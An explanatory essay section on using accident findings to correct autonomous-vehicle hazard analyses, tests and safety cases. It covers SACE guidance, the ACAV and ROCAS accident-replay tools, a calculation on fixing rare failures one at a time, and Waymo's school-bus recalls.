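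Teams can also examine only a limited number of possibilities. A model that rests on 20 assumptions has 190 pairs of assumptions that might fail together, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in all. Analysts have to choose which of these to examine, usually by judging which are plausible. El Badaoui and colleagues note that overlooking any unsafe control action may raise doubts about whether an analysis is complete, but they still had to decide which air taxi actions to address first, and gave high priority to about a third of them. If a team misjudges what is plausible, a longer list will not necessarily help.

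A fairer standard is whether a competent team could have found the problem and tested it with the information available at the time. By that standard, the 737 MAX was mainly a case of bad modelling. Boeing had identified its assumption about pilots and had a simulator to test it in, but left the alarms that made the real situation so confusing out of its tests. The Watchkeeper case is less clear. The false touchdown was foreseeable, but the crew's decision to override the checks is harder to predict from a diagram because it depended on the weather and on how the crew had come to see those checks.

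The Tesla crash at Delray Beach closely resembled the one at Williston almost three years earlier, and the second 737 MAX crash resembled the first. In both cases the earlier accident had already revealed the danger, but companies and regulators did too little about it. These failures do not show that accident analysis is unable to find causes, just as Boeing's simulator tests do not show that modelling is unable to. But an engineer choosing a method has to consider how people will use it under deadlines and commercial pressure, and both methods have worked less well under those conditions than their textbooks suggest.

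## Using accident findings to correct models, tests and safety cases

Suppose the hospital shuttle goes into service and its door catches a guide dog's lead. The passenger slips the loop off their wrist in time and escapes with a bruised knee. The company could add a second light beam at waist height and return the shuttle to service the next morning. The new beam might detect the next lead, but the hazard analysis, the tests and the safety case would still rely on the assumption that allowed the accident.

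A fuller correction takes five steps.

| Step | At the shuttle company |
|---|---|
| State the assumption that proved false | An unbroken beam and a locked door mean that nobody is boarding |
| Find everything in the hazard analysis that relies on it | The "start moving" command, and the green light on the supervisor's screen |
| Search for related scenarios | Coat belts, bag straps, the tube of a portable drip |
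| Add tests | Cords of different thickness, height and tension, in a simulator and in a real door |
| Revise the safety case | Withdraw the claim that the sensors detect anyone boarding until new results support it |

The second step can reveal problems that the accident did not. In its safety case, the company may have counted the supervisor as a separate safeguard, able to stop the shuttle if the computer made a mistake. But if the supervisor's green light comes from the same stored value as the computer's decision, an error in that value will make both wrong. The company would then have only one safeguard instead of two, whether or not a dog is involved.

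The accident is also evidence about the hazard analysis. If the team worked through a category called "lines" and nobody thought of a lead, the engineers have reason to doubt the other entries in the analysis too.

### Comparing the model with the world

In 2019, McDermid, Jia and Habli proposed a framework that connects the real world, the engineers' model of it, a system's operating data, and the safety case. Engineers use the data to find errors in the model, then correct the model and the argument that depends on it. The framework uses machine learning to turn operating data into evidence, so that engineers can update the safety case as the system's behaviour changes.

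Operating data can be as incomplete as a model. The shuttle's log would show an unbroken beam, a locked door and a normal departure. A program searching thousands of logs for unusual events would probably miss the accident, and the company would hear about it only from the passenger. Investigators therefore need complaints and staff reports as well as sensor data.

Hawkins and colleagues call for updates at several points in SACE, the University of York's guidance, which reached version 1.1 in July 2026. A loop labelled "Feedback and Iterate" connects all eight stages. If engineers discover a new hazard while reviewing a design, they have to return to hazard identification and repeat the later stages that depend on it. They may also have to expand or narrow their description of the machine's operating conditions as they learn more about its limits. Engineers use real experience most directly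 when they check their list of operating scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the list with field data from deployed systems to make sure it includes every situation those systems encountered. The July edition mainly revised the verification stage, so these instructions probably date from the first edition in 2022.

SACE covers only the work that engineers do before deployment, and leaves later work to "operational safety management". Yet the top claim in its model safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. An accident in the second year of service bears on that claim, but the company would need a procedure from outside SACE to deal with it.

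SACE's way of describing hazards is still useful after an accident. Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario by what the machine is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. They leave out the machine's beliefs, because a false belief is only a possible cause. For the shuttle, the scenario is that it starts to move from a stop while a passenger is boarding. The dog's lead explains why the computer believed the doorway was clear, but a faulty sensor or a supervisor's mistaken instruction could produce the same scenario, so engineers trying to prevent it have to consider those causes too.

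### Replaying accidents in a simulator

Engineers can rebuild an accident in a simulator by converting the recorded positions of the car and everything it detected into positions on the simulator's map, then running the last seconds again. If the accident happens again, they can change one thing at a time and see whether it still happens. Doing this by hand is slow, and in 2024 two research teams published software that automates much of it.

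*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that analyses a recording of the messages that the parts of a car's driving software send one another. These messages contain the car's position, the objects it detects, the paths it predicts for them and its own plans. The program cuts the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and keeps only the stretches in which the car was near a junction, a crossing, a stop sign or another road user. It then uses rules based on California's driver handbook and traffic laws to mark risky frames, such as those in which the car decides to overtake at a junction.

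For each marked frame, the program compares what the software expected with what happened next, which it knows from the rest of the recording. It checks in order whether the software:

1. ignored the other road user;
2. predicted the wrong path for it;
3. chose a bad manoeuvre;
4. chose a bad speed;
5. made a sound plan that the car failed to follow, for example because it skidded.

In one case, the program shortened a recording from 17 seconds to four. The car had overtaken one vehicle near a junction without correctly predicting the path of a second. By the time it predicted that path correctly, it was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres from the second vehicle. It then decided to give way, but it was too late.

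Sun and colleagues tested the program on 110 simulated accidents involving Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. It removed 62% of the frames before the accidents, kept 94% of the critical ones and identified causes in 103 accidents. To check its accuracy, the team put known faults into Apollo and recorded another 1,206 accidents. The program correctly identified the cause of 96% of the accidents caused by prediction faults and 86% of those caused by planning faults.

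These are good results, but the test accidents were unusual. All 103 happened in simulated rain or snow, and the program listed loss of control as a cause of every one, which doesn't help an engineer decide what to repair first. The team also left out accidents where another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, the most common type in California's reports, and acknowledged that the program may not analyse them well.

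The program also depends on what the driving software records. When the team applied it to Autoware, another driving software package, it could not identify two of the five types of cause because the messages lacked the necessary entries.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) looks for the smallest change that would have prevented an accident. The program replays the accident and alters the surroundings as little as possible until the accident no longer happens, which identifies the object that triggered it. It then compares the software's internal messages in the two runs to find which part of the software first behaved differently. Finally, it restores the original surroundings and alters that part's settings until the accident disappears again. The car must drive as it originally did until shortly before the accident, because otherwise the program could prevent any collision by keeping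 the car parked.

In one example, a car stopped abruptly on a roundabout, where another vehicle could have run into it. The accident no longer occurred when the program removed a red truck ahead. The truck looked slightly like a red traffic light, so the car's software estimated a probability of about 0.2 that it should brake, and it was set to brake at anything above 0.1.

Feng and colleagues studied 144 simulated accidents of 12 types involving the driving software Apollo and found a responsible setting for ten of the types. In the other two, the software lacked a necessary feature, such as a way to avoid vehicles approaching from the side, so changing the settings would not have helped. Apollo has 1,114 settings. They first identified the responsible part of the software, which reduced the number of settings to search by about 86% on average. Without that step, the search found nothing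 in 12 hours.

A setting that prevents one accident may cause another. In a different case, a car braked for a traffic light meant for another road, and Feng and colleagues' program prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that setting, the car could drive through a red light on its own road even if the software put the probability that it should brake at 0.8. The researchers tried the changed settings on 200 slight variations of the original runs, and the car completed more of its trips than before. But slight variations of a false alarm do not show whether the car will stop when it should. The researchers say that a person still has to examine each setting to understand the accident, and that their program can help tune settings but not fix them.

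Both teams used simulated accidents, and their programs look for causes only in the driving software and its immediate surroundings. Given the Tempe recordings, the programs might have found the discarded positions or the delay in braking, but not Uber's decision to remove the second operator. Du and Chen's software can also assign responsibility to people, but only for what someone has recorded.

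### Why fixing each failure is not enough

Koopman has objected to the habit of driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. If a great many unexpected situations can cause accidents, and each is very rare, engineers can fix every failure they see and still hardly reduce the danger.

A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two fleets each start with ten accidents per million miles. In the first, ten kinds of failure each cause one accident per million miles on average. In the second, 10,000 kinds each cause one per billion miles. Engineers permanently remove each kind of failure the first time it causes an accident. If a kind occurs r times per mile on average, the chance that it has not appeared after m miles is e^(−rm).

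| | Ten common kinds | 10,000 rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million miles at the start | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 million miles | 3.7 | 9.99 |
| After 10 million miles | Under 0.001 | 9.9 |

The engineers of the second fleet would have made about 100 successful repairs but reduced the accident rate by only 1%. Each repair would look convincing, because the same accident would never happen again. The engineers could not tell from the first few accidents which fleet they had, because in both fleets those accidents would mostly be of different kinds.

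Engineers should use a finding to correct a whole class of scenarios. Suppose the 10,000 kinds of scenario fall into 100 classes of 100, and engineers remove an entire class whenever one of its members causes an accident. After ten million miles, the accident rate would be 3.7 per million miles, compared with 9.9 if they removed only the kinds that had caused accidents. The shuttle company could apply this approach by addressing everything that can connect a passenger to a closing door, not only leads.

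That is a large improvement, but 3.7 accidents per million miles is still far too many. The figure also assumes that the engineers defined the class correctly and that the repair works for all of it. They can test this by setting aside some members of the class while they design the repair, then testing the repair on them. If it works for leads but fails for drip tubes, it is too narrow. Passing the test supports a claim only about that class. To argue that unseen failures are rare, the company needs other evidence, such as a long period of operation in which no new class appears.

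### Waymo's cars and school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. Other states have similar laws. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to make its robotaxis obey these laws reliably.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that a local television station showed a video of the incident. Because there was no crash, the federal crash-reporting rules did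 not apply. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The feature had been harmless when cars waited for school buses, until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

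Waymo's engineers noticed in October that their cars were passing school buses more often, and traced the behaviour to this feature. The company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. On 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses, Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall, which put the completed repair on record. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions. It believed its corrections were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

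By late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations since the start of the school year, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026). One of the later violations shows how the repair could work as intended and still not be enough.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed it, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

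In January, as in the autumn, a car that had stopped for a school bus moved off while the bus was still showing its signals. In SACE's terms, the hazardous scenario was the same, but the cause was different. In the autumn, the software had given too much weight to keeping out of the way, whereas in January it acted on a wrong answer from a human assistant. If engineers had tested the new software by replaying the autumn incidents in a simulator, it could have passed every time, because those incidents would not include the assistant's mistake.

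The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain why the assistant answered "No". The video may have been poor, or other cars driving past may have misled the assistant. Either way, a correction for the whole scenario would have included the remote assistant. For example, Waymo could require a second person to agree before a car passes a bus that the car's own sensors classify as showing signals. This would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a bus with a broken light, which seems a minor drawback where children are crossing.

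Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, to examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles.

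The correction may still have had an effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the period since then includes up to 35 weeks of school. If ten incidents had happened in the first nine weeks and 15 in the next 35, 60% would have come after the correction, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 60%. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) pointed out. Even a lower rate would not support a claim that the defect is gone.

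Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because schools were closed for part of that time and a violation does not always lead to a citation. For example, the first incident that Waymo linked to the defect, on 22 September 2025, did not result in a citation. Waymo found that incident through its own monitoring, and the results of that monitoring since March would be much better evidence.

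*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more recalls at the end of November 2026, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One was for entering closed motorway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police officers gave hand signals. The hand-signal problem may have a different software cause from the school bus problem. But if engineers had described the school bus failure as "the car stops for a signal and moves before the signal ends", and then listed other signals that a car must wait for, a police officer's raised hand would have been an obvious one to test.
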